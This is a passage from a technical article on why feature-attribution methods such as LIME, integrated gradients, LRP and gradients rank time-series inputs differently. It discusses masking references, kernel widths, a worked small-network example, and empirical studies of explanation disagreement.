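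Replacing a masked segment with its mean, which is also the default in LIME for images, can hide the segment's influence on the prediction. If a linear model gives all steps in a segment the same weight, the differences from the mean cancel and the segment scores exactly zero. A model that relies on the average exhaust temperature over the last 16 steps would therefore seem to ignore those steps. The problem is worse with one of the two segmentations that Solís-Martín and colleagues used. It places the borders so that readings differ as little as possible from their segment's mean, which means that masking also changes the window as little as possible.

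In their tests, the values used to replace segments strongly affected whether similar windows received similar explanations. On a consistency scale where 1 is best, LIME scored 0.55 with zeros and 0.35 with ones, but only 0.11 to 0.13 with the segment mean or noise. The higher score for zeros does not by itself show that zero is the right reference.

Papadeas and colleagues found that zeros and the average training series usually performed about equally well. When they differed substantially, the average was mostly better. But for one classifier of hand movements, the average did better on one evaluation test and zeros did better on another.

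Segments may make the choice of reference data less critical. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one test series from each of four data sets, using ten sets of reference data. Standard SHAP, which does not group points into segments, was the most sensitive of the six methods. The segment-based methods were more consistent, though two of them varied considerably between data sets.

### Kernel width, samples and penalty

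For nonlinear models, the kernel width determines which comparisons most affect the scores. Suppose a machine's alarm score rises by 0.8 if a burst of vibration occurs in segment 3, segment 7 or both, and by 0.3 if the temperature is high in segment 10. All three signals are present. With a very wide kernel, segments 3 and 7 score 0.4 each and segment 10 scores 0.3. With a very narrow kernel, only samples with one masked segment affect the scores. Masking one burst changes nothing because the other remains, so segments 3 and 7 score 0 and segment 10 moves from last to first. Both rankings are correct, but the narrow kernel measures the effect of masking one segment of the actual window, while the wide kernel measures a segment's average effect across random combinations of segments.

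A reported kernel width means little unless the paper also gives the distance. Garreau and Mardaoui and Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, both give 0.25 as LIME's default for images. But Garreau and Mardaoui use the cosine distance between masks, with $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ in the weight, while Tan and colleagues use the number of masked segments as the squared distance. For ten segments, the weights differ enormously:

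| Masked segments | Weight, cosine distance | Weight, number of masked segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | $10^{-7}$ |
| 5 | 0.50 | $10^{-35}$ |
| 9 | 0.02 | $10^{-63}$ |

When the weights are as small as those in the last column, the penalty outweighs the error term in the fit. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's coefficients then shrink towards zero and the linear model explains almost none of the variation in the output.

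The small weights also make the ranking depend partly on chance, which shrinking all scores equally would not do. If LIME keeps or masks each of ten segments with equal probability, a given segment is the only one masked in about one of 1,000 samples on average, and about 38% of segments are never masked alone. Samples with more masked segments have almost no weight, so each segment's score is roughly proportional to the number of samples in which it alone is masked. Two equally important segments may therefore get scores of zero and two units if the first is never masked alone and the second is masked alone twice.

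This is one reason repeated runs differ. Drawing mostly lightly masked samples avoids it. The sampling procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues partly does this, because it first draws the number of segments to keep, with all numbers equally likely. About one sample in ten then has a single masked segment, instead of one in a hundred.

With a suitable kernel, the ridge penalty matters little. Garreau and Mardaoui neglect it in their theory because LIME's default of 1,000 samples far outweighs a penalty of $\lambda = 1$. Allowing only $K$ nonzero coefficients has a more visible effect, since all other segments tie at zero. With 200 segments and $K = 10$, 190 segments tie for last place in the ranking.

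Distances between masks also don't depend on what the segments contain, so masking a flat stretch near zero counts as much as masking a spike. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* therefore offers cosine distance, Euclidean distance and dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching or compressing them in time to line up their shapes.

### Masks that break the series

Masking can produce series that no sensor would record. Suppose a standardised channel stays near 2 throughout the window and never changes by more than 0.1 between steps. Replacing a middle segment with zeros creates two jumps of about 2, twenty times the largest real change. With ten segments and random masks, an average sample has 4.5 such jumps. The jumps break the series' autocorrelation (the similarity between neighbouring readings) and make the sample off-distribution.

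The model may then react to the jumps instead of the missing readings. If a fault detector returns 1 when a window contains a jump greater than 1, and 0 otherwise, it returns 0 for the original window, but masking any single segment raises the output to 1. With a narrow kernel, LIME gives every segment a score of −1, as if each were equally strong evidence against a fault.

Tan and colleagues propose a version of LIME that adds noise to the input instead of masking it, so it needs no replacement value. When fitted to single points without a penalty, it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, and these approach the gradient as the noise shrinks. But independent noise at each step also disturbs the autocorrelation. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, warn that such noise can produce economically impossible series. They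 also ask what "local" should mean in time, since a sample could resemble the original in its adjacent readings or in its overall pattern of past values.

Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, redesigned three parts of LIME for time series classifiers. A University of Würzburg lecture describes the steps:

- **Segments:** The method compares short windows of the series by their correlation and joins a window to the next one if the next one is its closest match. It then adjusts the borders by comparing the ratio of mean to standard deviation on either side.
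- **Replacement:** It splits the series into frequencies, finds one that persists throughout and turns it back into a series. This background signal fills the masked segments.
- **Weights:** It measures the distance between each sample and the original with dynamic time warping.

Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperformed earlier versions of LIME for time series on various classification tasks. The background signal suits a recording with a steady rhythm but may be a poor substitute in a series without one, such as an engine's temperature during a climb. According to the lecture, nobody has analysed the method theoretically, so the formulas for fixed replacements do not automatically apply to it.

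Mey and Neufeld replaced each frequency band with the same band from recordings of the opposite class. The replacements are real data, but the combination of bands may still be unusual. They also masked the whole data set at once, so their scores describe the model's general behaviour rather than a single prediction. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* trains a generative model to produce replacements that resemble the training data. In the paper's experiments, the method addressed the off-distribution problem and identified fewer critical features than existing methods.

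Realistic replacements change what a score measures. If the rest of a heartbeat almost determines the missing part, a good generative model will fill in nearly the same values and the output will hardly change, so the segment scores close to zero even if the classifier uses it directly. If the replacement comes from the opposite class, a segment that looks the same in both classes scores zero. Replacing a segment with zeros removes more of the signal, but it can trigger responses that the model would never show on real data.

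## Why the four methods rank the same inputs differently

A network with three inputs is small enough to check by hand, yet it can give the four methods four different rankings. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be readings of one sensor at three consecutive time steps, and let the model be

$$f(x) = 1.25\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 3)$$

Raising $x_1$ increases the output until $x_1$ reaches 1 and has no effect after that. The last term is an interaction, because it is zero until $x_2$ and $x_3$ together exceed 3. For readings of 2, 1 and 3, the three terms are 1.25, 0.5 and 2, so the output is 3.75.

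LRP also depends on how the network computes this function. For readings of zero or more, four hidden ReLU neurons are enough:

$$f(x) = 1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 3)$$

### Four methods, four orders

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ |
| IG, baseline of zero | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ |
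| LRP-0 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
| LIME, masked readings set to zero | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |

The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero because the reading of 2 lies on the flat part of its curve. A small rise in $x_2$ changes the output through two terms, with slopes of 0.5 and 2, and a small rise in $x_3$ changes it through one term with a slope of 2.

IG scales all three readings together from zero to their actual values. The sum $x_2 + x_3$ grows from 0 to 4 and reaches 3 after three quarters of the path, so the interaction has a nonzero slope only in the last quarter. The score of $x_2$ is therefore $1 \times (0.5 + 2 \times 0.25) = 1$, and that of $x_3$ is $3 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. The score of $x_1$ is the full 1.25 that it added along the path.

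Under LRP-0, the interaction neuron has a relevance of 2. It receives 1 from $x_2$, 3 from $x_3$ and −3 from its bias, which add up to 1. Splitting the relevance proportionally therefore gives 2 to $x_2$, 6 to $x_3$ and −6 to the bias. The relevance that reaches $x_1$ through its two neurons cancels out. The three inputs receive a total of 8.5, more than twice the output, and the biases receive −4.75.

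With three inputs, LIME can run the model on all eight masks, so there is no sampling error. With equal weights and no penalty, a coefficient is the average change in the output when LIME keeps a reading instead of masking it. The interaction contributes 2 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both present and 0 otherwise, so keeping either one adds 1 on average.

None of the four calculations contains a mistake, but IG and LIME rank the readings in opposite orders, so their Spearman correlation is −1. They disagree even though both use a reference of zero and both sets of scores add up to 3.75. The other pairs of methods have correlations of 0.5 or −0.5.

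### Changing one setting at a time

Small changes in the settings can move a method to another method's ranking.

| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with biases left out of the split | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Same scores as IG |
| LIME with only single removals | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Same order as the gradient |
| IG with a baseline of (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | $x_3$ first, the others tie |
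| Gradient times input, with 1 subtracted from every reading | 0 | 0 | 4 | $x_3$ first, the others tie |

Without the bias, LRP splits the interaction neuron's relevance of 2 in the ratio 1 to 3, giving 0.5 and 1.5. IG gives the same split because the neuron is off at the baseline, switches on once along the path and then rises at a constant slope. The other three hidden neurons behave similarly, so all the scores match. LRP and IG generally differ in networks with more layers or with neurons that are already active at the baseline.

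The match also depends on how the network computes the function. A programmer could compute $\min(x_1, 1)$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$ without changing any output. The neuron for $x_1$ then outputs zero, so it receives no relevance, and LRP without biases gives scores of 0, 1.5 and 2.25. This moves $x_1$ from second place to last. IG and LRP-0 give the same scores for both versions.

**Kernel width.** Suppose LIME multiplies a sample's weight by $q$ for every masked reading. Its scores are then

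$$\left(1.25,\quad 0.5 + \frac{2}{1+q},\quad \frac{2}{1+q}\right)$$

A $q$ of 1 gives the equal-weight scores, and a $q$ close to 0 gives the scores for single removals. When $q$ falls below 0.6, $x_3$ moves above $x_1$, and LIME ranks the inputs in the same order as the gradient. If the squared distance is the number of masked readings, this happens at a kernel width of about 1.4. The scores for single removals add up to 5.75 instead of 3.75 because removing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ eliminates the interaction's full 2 units, so both readings get credit for them.

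With a baseline of 1 for every reading, IG attributes the output's rise from 1.75 to 3.75 entirely to $x_3$, because $x_2$ equals its baseline and $x_1$ moves along the flat part of its curve.

Subtracting 1 from every reading has the same effect as the pixel shift that Kindermans and colleagues tested. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 here, multiplies the unchanged gradients by 1, 0 and 2 instead of 2, 1 and 3, so the score of $x_2$ falls from 2.5 to 0. Standardising a channel makes the same kind of change, though engineers usually don't think of it as part of the explanation.

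### Where the differences come from

Sarpong and Commey describe an attribution method by five choices. The value function defines what it means for an input to be absent, and the reference is what the input is compared with. The path is the route from the reference to the input. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as local, and the conservation rule determines how a method such as LRP divides relevance. These choices explain most, but not all, of the differences in the small network.

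| Cause of disagreement | Example in the network | Related choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slope or contribution | $x_1$ scores 0 by gradient and 1.25 by IG | None of the five directly |
| Reference | A baseline of 1 removes all credit from $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Reference, value function |
| Interactions | IG splits 2 units into 0.5 and 1.5, LIME into 1 and 1 | Path, value function, conservation rule |
| Size of the neighbourhood | A narrower kernel puts $x_3$ above $x_1$ | Perturbation distribution |
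| Grouping | One segment for $x_2$ and $x_3$ removes the disagreement | None of the five directly |

With a reference of zero, dividing each IG score by its reading turns the contributions into average slopes of 0.625, 1.0 and 0.5. The same division turns LIME's scores into 0.625, 1.5 and 0.33. Both methods now rank the readings $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$, whereas their contributions had opposite orders. Much of their apparent conflict came from multiplying by a large $x_3$ and a small $x_2$.

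Interactions can make two methods disagree even more than they do in this network. In the heart-attack model of Dejl and colleagues, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, $x_1$ is chest pain and $x_2$ is a symptom that counts against it. When both are present, the output is zero. IG from a zero baseline gives both a score of zero, because the neuron stays off along the whole path. LIME with equally weighted masks gives 0.45 and −0.45, because one of the four masks keeps the chest pain and removes the other symptom, which raises the output to 0.9. Dejl and colleagues say that features conflict when one set at least partly reverses the change that another set produces, and they measure the conflict by the amount reversed, which is 0.9 here. Their own attribution method reports positive and negative influences separately so that they do not cancel.

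Dependence between inputs can also change the ranking. *GRANITE* (2026), which presents a method for finding regions of the input space where explanations agree, shows that even when a feature enters the model linearly, its score depends on whether the replacement values account for its correlation with another feature. In the sensor network, suppose $x_3$ is always three times $x_2$ in real recordings. If we remove one of them and choose a realistic replacement, the other determines its value, so nothing changes and both score zero. If a masked $x_1$ is still set to zero, $x_1$ moves from last place to first.

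Grouping time steps into segments affects the rankings most when a segment border separates inputs that interact. Each segment's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. For LIME, refitting with the segments as features gives the same result in this example. If one segment covers steps 2 and 3, it scores 4.5 by gradient, 2.5 by IG, 8.5 by LRP-0 and 2.5 by LIME, and all four methods rank it above step 1. If the segment covers steps 1 and 2, LRP-0 ranks step 3 first, while the other three methods rank the segment first.

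Results from a single method can also vary in this way. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, describes earlier work in which the focus of a heat map moved when the size of the masked window changed. Sarpong and Commey treat grouping as part of the problem definition, and their reporting checklist lists it separately from the five choices.

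### How much the reference explains

Koenen and Wright sort the methods for neural networks into four groups by what their scores measure:

- **Prediction-sensitive methods** measure slopes. They include the gradient and SmoothGrad.
- **Fixed-reference methods** estimate contributions relative to a reference that the user does not choose, often zero. They include gradient times input and LRP.
- **Reference-based methods** measure contributions relative to a chosen baseline. They include IG.
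- **Shapley-based methods** measure contributions relative to the average prediction, using many baselines. They include expected gradients.

LIME is not in any of these groups. When it uses zeros as replacement values, it behaves most like a reference-based method. Its equal-weight scores for the sensor network match the Shapley values for a reference of zero because the only interaction is between two readings.

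Koenen and Wright argue that differences in the reference cause most of the disagreement. A shift in the reference can change every ranking even though each variable's new scores correlate perfectly with its old ones. Suppose a model adds two variables, $x_1$ with a mean of 0 and $x_2$ with a mean of 2. For an input of (0.5, 2.1), a reference of zero gives scores of 0.5 and 2.1, so $x_2$ ranks first. A reference at the means gives 0.5 and 0.1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Moving the reference from zero to the means lowers the score of $x_2$ by 2 for every input, so its two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 across the data.

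On COMPAS, a tabular data set about criminal defendants, the methods ranked the variables differently for individual people, as in the study by Krishna and colleagues. But the scores for a single variable, compared across people, correlated strongly between all the methods except plain gradients.

To test the argument against known effects, Koenen and Wright generated data from the formula

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon$$

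where $g$ sets the shape of the effect, $\beta_j$ its strength, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They trained dense networks on the data and measured, for each variable, the correlation between its attributions and its true effects $\beta_j\, g(X_j)$ across 1,000 test cases. In the main comparison of scaling methods, they used 12 equally strong variables and repeated each setting 200 times.

When continuous variables were standardised to a mean of zero, most methods recovered similar patterns, except the plain-gradient methods and the alpha-beta version of LRP. Without standardisation, methods with a zero reference did worse and became less stable, especially for nonlinear effects. Setting the baseline to each variable's mean fixed this problem for IG. LRP-0 has no baseline to set, and it gave only moderate correlations for nonlinear effects even on standardised data.

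The simulation with 10 relevant variables out of 20, where the gradient did well for linear effects, tested the ranking of absolute scores instead. Methods that used the means as a single baseline did clearly worse on this test than Shapley-based methods, although the two groups had been almost equal in the correlation test. Koenen and Wright suggest that the shifted scores may have disrupted the rankings, or that averaging over many baselines may keep the scores of irrelevant variables closer to zero. A method can therefore track each variable's effect well and still rank the variables poorly for a single case.

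These results support the claim that references matter, but interactions could not play much of a role in the simulation because each variable contributes separately in its formula. For such a model, IG and unpenalised LIME give identical scores when they use the same reference, whatever the path or kernel. Both methods also give 1.25, 0.5 and 0 for the sensor network when its interaction term is removed. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they left out interactions and correlated variables. Sensor windows usually contain both, so the reference probably explains less of the disagreement there.

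### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure. Each method replaces the model $f$ with a simple model $g$, usually linear, that fits as well as possible on altered versions of the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

The random variable $\xi$ determines how the input is altered, and $\ell$ measures the error of the fit. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the attributions. Methods differ only in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$.

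| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus noise of a fixed strength | Slopes |
| IG, baseline of zero | The input times a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The input times a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | The input with some values set to zero | Outputs |

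Han and colleagues exclude LRP because it violates implementation invariance. Its scores depend on how the network is wired, as in the rewired sensor network, and not only on the function that $g$ is supposed to approximate. LRP-0 in a ReLU network is a partial exception because it gives the same scores as gradient times input.

In their "no free lunch" theorem, $d$ is the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple type could achieve over all possible inputs. Under the theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of an input $x$, its worst error in some other neighbourhood of $x$ is at least $d$. The proof finds the input where the explanation fits worst and uses the straight line from $x$ to that input as the second neighbourhood.

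In the sensor network, for example, the gradient predicts the output exactly as long as $x_1$ stays above 1 and $x_2 + x_3$ stays above 3. If $x_3$ drops to zero, however, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 6, when it actually falls by 2. LIME with single removals predicts this fall correctly. But if $x_3$ rises by 0.1, LIME's score of 2.0, or 0.67 per unit, predicts an increase of 0.067, while the output actually rises by 0.2.

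The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only readings that no sensor would produce. The theorem also compares an explanation with the model, not with another explanation, so it does not imply that two methods must rank the inputs differently. If the model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem does not show that any explanation must fail.

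Methods can still disagree about a linear model. Han and colleagues show that the gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, while IG, gradient times input and LIME return each weight times its input. The difference comes from how the error measure treats the input, not from the neighbourhood. A small change to the error measure removes the multiplication by the input, which turns IG into the average gradient along the path.

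Han and colleagues hold that an explanation should recover the weights, and for continuous data they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or the modified version of IG. Koenen and Wright reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect an ideal attribution for a linear model to be proportional to the weight times the input, so they consider the gradient unsuitable for explaining what a variable contributed. The two groups disagree because they want explanations to answer different questions, as in the example of the two investments, and neither has made a mathematical error.

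In experiments on life-expectancy and credit data, the methods fell into the two groups that this analysis predicts. With continuous data, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, and so did LIME, IG and gradient times input. Each group also did best when the test altered the inputs the way its own methods do. Methods in the LIME and IG group identified unimportant features best when the test replaced values with zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. A test can therefore favour a method simply because both alter the inputs in similar ways.

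### What complete and linear scores cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP have both properties.

Their main theorem is about inferring how a model behaves near an input. A user sees the score of one feature and has to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough, which holds for ReLU networks of moderate size, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. For any decision rule based on a complete and linear method,

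$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity and sensitivity are the rates of correct decisions for the two behaviours, each measured on the model where that rate is lowest. Guessing achieves the same trade-off between them, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two versions of the sensor network show why. Replace its first term, $1.25\min(x_1, 1)$, with one of these functions:

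- **Version A** stays at 0 until $x_1$ reaches 1.75 and then rises with a slope of 5.
- **Version B** rises with a slope of 1.25 until $x_1$ reaches 1.8 and then falls with a slope of −5.

Both functions are 0 at zero and 1.25 at $x_1 = 2$. With a baseline of zero, IG therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1.25 in both versions, as in the original network. But raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 increases the output by 0.5 in version A and decreases it by 0.5 in version B. The gradient distinguishes the two versions, with a value of 5 in A and −5 in B.

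Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for every possible score and every local behaviour. They also prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature, but this guarantee does not extend to larger changes. The impossibility result does not apply to linear models.

The theorem covers the worst case over all models, so the scores might be more informative for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Predictions from IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all methods were close to guessing. Their version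 of LIME added noise around the input instead of masking it, so its results may not carry over to LIME with segments.

For questions like these, running the model on altered inputs is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, the check gives no false alarms and detects over 90% of real effects. That is a lot of runs for ten features, and the number needed rises exponentially with the number of features.

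*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows from the prediction. If the user assumes little or nothing about the model, common explanations add nothing. They become informative if the user can assume the model is simple or robust.

### Whether disagreement is unavoidable

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what the scores of complete and linear methods, such as IG and SHAP, reveal about a model's local behaviour. In the models constructed for the proof, every such method gives the feature in question the same score, and that score does not show whether the output rises or falls. The theorem therefore does not support Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. They cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a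 short list of reasonable properties at once, but IG and SHAP satisfy both of the properties in the theorem.

IG, LIME and LRP-0 can also rank the sensor network's inputs identically. Suppose 1 is the sensor's average reading and the engineer subtracts it before training. With the average as the reference, IG and LIME both give scores of 0, 0 and 2, and LRP-0 gives 0, 0 and 4. All three put the same reading first but can't rank the other two, which tie at zero. Only the gradient still puts $x_2$ first, because it doesn't use a reference.

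Some differences remain even when the settings match. With a reference of zero, the original IG and LIME scores pass every check in Sarpong and Commey's protocol for investigating disagreement, so their opposite rankings count as substantive disagreement.

Elsewhere, Sarpong and Commey state the stricter principle that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Taken literally, this leaves little to learn from comparing IG with LIME, because IG has a path and LIME has a distribution of masks. But their remaining difference in the sensor network does show that at least two readings interact in the model. If each reading contributed separately, IG and LIME would give identical scores once they shared a reference.

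An analyst can follow up on such a difference by scoring the interaction separately. If LIME's linear model gets one extra term for $x_2$ and $x_3$ both being present, it fits all eight outputs exactly:

$$1.25\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 + 2\,z_2 z_3$$

where $z_s$ is 1 if LIME keeps reading $s$ and 0 if it masks it. The kernel width no longer matters, and there is no need to divide the 2 units between the two readings. Sarpong and Commey describe similar extensions of IG and the Shapley value that give scores to pairs of inputs. The difficulty is the number of pairs. An engine window with 3,200 points has about 5.1 million of them, while ten segments have only 45.

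## How far the rankings agree on trained models

A network with three inputs shows that the four methods can disagree, but not how often they do in practice. Krishna and colleagues, who named the disagreement problem in 2022, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

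Of the interviewees, 21 said that two explanations disagreed if their top features differed, 19 if a top feature had opposite signs, 18 if the top features were in a different order, and 16 if particular features, such as salary and credit score, were in a different order. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last two columns of the table give the average result for two unrelated rankings, assuming that both signs are equally common.

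| Measure | What it counts | Chance level, top 5 of 7 features | Chance level, top 11 of 44 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-$k$ sets | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only at the same rank | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top-$k$ sets with the same sign | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same rank and the same sign | 0.07 | 0.01 |
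| Rank correlation | Spearman's $\rho$ | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same agreement value can mean different things depending on the level expected by chance. Two top-5 sets drawn from seven features always share at least three, so their feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. The signs of the scores also matter when comparing correlations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two lists of scores with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The lists rank the features identically by absolute value, but their signs differ.

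### Tabular data and text

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) and KernelSHAP. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to masked inputs, but it weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Where a method needed samples or steps, they used enough that adding more barely changed the scores, so sampling error should explain little of the disagreement. They used two tabular data sets, on criminal defendants (COMPAS) and loan applicants, along with news texts and photos, but no sensor data.

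On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but the rankings disagreed strongly between these two groups. Han and colleagues' theory predicts this split between slopes and contributions. Because the network used ReLUs, LRP-0 would have equalled gradient times input, so it would also have agreed with IG and disagreed with the gradient. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants.

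Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which have 20 features, than on the dataset with 7. Krishna and colleagues suggest that rankings can differ in more ways when there are more features. If so, rankings of the thousands of points in a sensor window should agree even less. Disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

The model in the study closest to a time-series model was an LSTM that sorted news texts by topic. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4. Of the four gradient-based methods, all but IG correlated more strongly with one another. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, so they disagreed less sharply than they had on COMPAS. The network represents each word by 300 numbers, and combining their scores into one score per word may have removed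 part of the difference.

For most pairs of methods, rank agreement on the texts was below 0.1. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which makes the disagreement sound larger than it is. If a second method puts one new word at the top and keeps all the others in order, the two methods share 10 of their top 11 words, but their rank agreement is zero.

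Sarpong and Commey say the study found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. The study's text contains no such median, and a single figure would hide differences such as the gap between image patches and single pixels described earlier.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. According to the appendix, each pair came from the example in the data set on which the two methods' rankings correlated most, but 68% of answers still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. Common reasons for choosing a method were the theory behind it, how recent its paper was, and whether its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had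 encountered disagreement in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve it, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

### Twelve methods on time series

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, made a similar comparison on time series. They trained a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, a convolutional network originally built for images, on six data sets that include heartbeats, hand gestures and pen movements. They then explained 100 test samples from each set with 12 methods:

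- five gradient-based methods: the gradient (saliency), gradient times input, IG, GradientSHAP and guided backpropagation
- four methods that alter the input: occlusion, feature ablation, feature permutation and Dynamask, which learns a mask of important points
- LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling

They standardised the data, used a zero baseline and did not tune the methods. For each pair of methods, they computed the Pearson and Spearman correlations over all points and the Jaccard overlap of the top 10% of points. Two unrelated rankings would have an overlap of about 0.05.

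KernelSHAP and Dynamask differed most from the other methods, and LIME was also less similar to the rest. Feature ablation and feature permutation gave nearly the same results. Mercier and colleagues show the correlations for two data sets, FordA and CharacterTrajectories, and report the same pattern on the other four.

LIME's position conflicts with the results of Krishna and colleagues, who found that LIME agreed most with the other methods. Too few samples may explain part of the conflict, because the resulting chance variation would lower LIME's correlation with any other method. Mercier and colleagues describe no segmentation, so LIME probably had to score every point separately, 500 in a FordA recording and 546 in a pen movement. Sampling variation can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP was the outlier on news texts even after Krishna and colleagues had checked that its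 scores had settled.

The more recent *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes disagreement between methods as frequent. It illustrates this with one series in which different methods mark different time steps for the same prediction.

### Gradient times input in place of LRP

Mercier and colleagues did not test LRP. Their network consists of convolutions, dense layers, ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation, so LRP-0 again equals gradient times input, as long as each pooling step passes its relevance to the largest value. Their results for gradient times input therefore also apply to LRP-0, and approximately to LRP-epsilon with a very small epsilon.

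They reveal much less about the alpha-beta rule, or about LRP in an LSTM, because the equality fails in both cases.

It is hard to find a paper that measures the correlation between LRP and LIME on the same temporal model, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *TF-LIME* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2025) comes close, using both LRP-epsilon and LIME as baselines for a new version of LIME that masks blocks of time and frequency. But similar results on a shared test would not show that the two methods agree. If four points matter, LRP could find only the first two and LIME only the last two, so that each finds half of the points but they have none in common.

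### Smooth and rough score maps

Mercier and colleagues also measured how much the scores change from one time step to the next. For each channel, they averaged the absolute differences between neighbouring scores over the sample. Lower values mean smoother maps.

| Data set | Steps × channels | Saliency | Gradient times input | IG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 50 × 3 | 0.118 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.112 |
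| CharacterTrajectories | 182 × 3 | 0.075 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| ECG5000 | 140 × 1 | 0.144 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| FaceDetection | 62 × 144 | 0.117 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| FordA | 500 × 1 | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 945 × 1 | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.093 |

Saliency was rougher than IG on all six data sets, and more than twice as rough on the heartbeats in ECG5000. Mercier and colleagues attribute the roughness of gradient-based maps to noisy gradients. Multiplying by the input, which shrinks the scores of all readings near the channel's average, probably matters more to IG's smoothness than averaging gradients along a path. Gradient times input uses only one gradient and is about as smooth as IG, so the averaging does not seem to be what makes IG smoother.

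These figures need some caution because doubling every score doubles the measure without changing the ranking, and the paper's description of the measure does not mention putting the scores on a common scale first. A map can also be smooth because it barely distinguishes between points. FaceDetection has 8,928 points per sample, and LIME's value of 0.001 probably means that nearly all of them received the same score.

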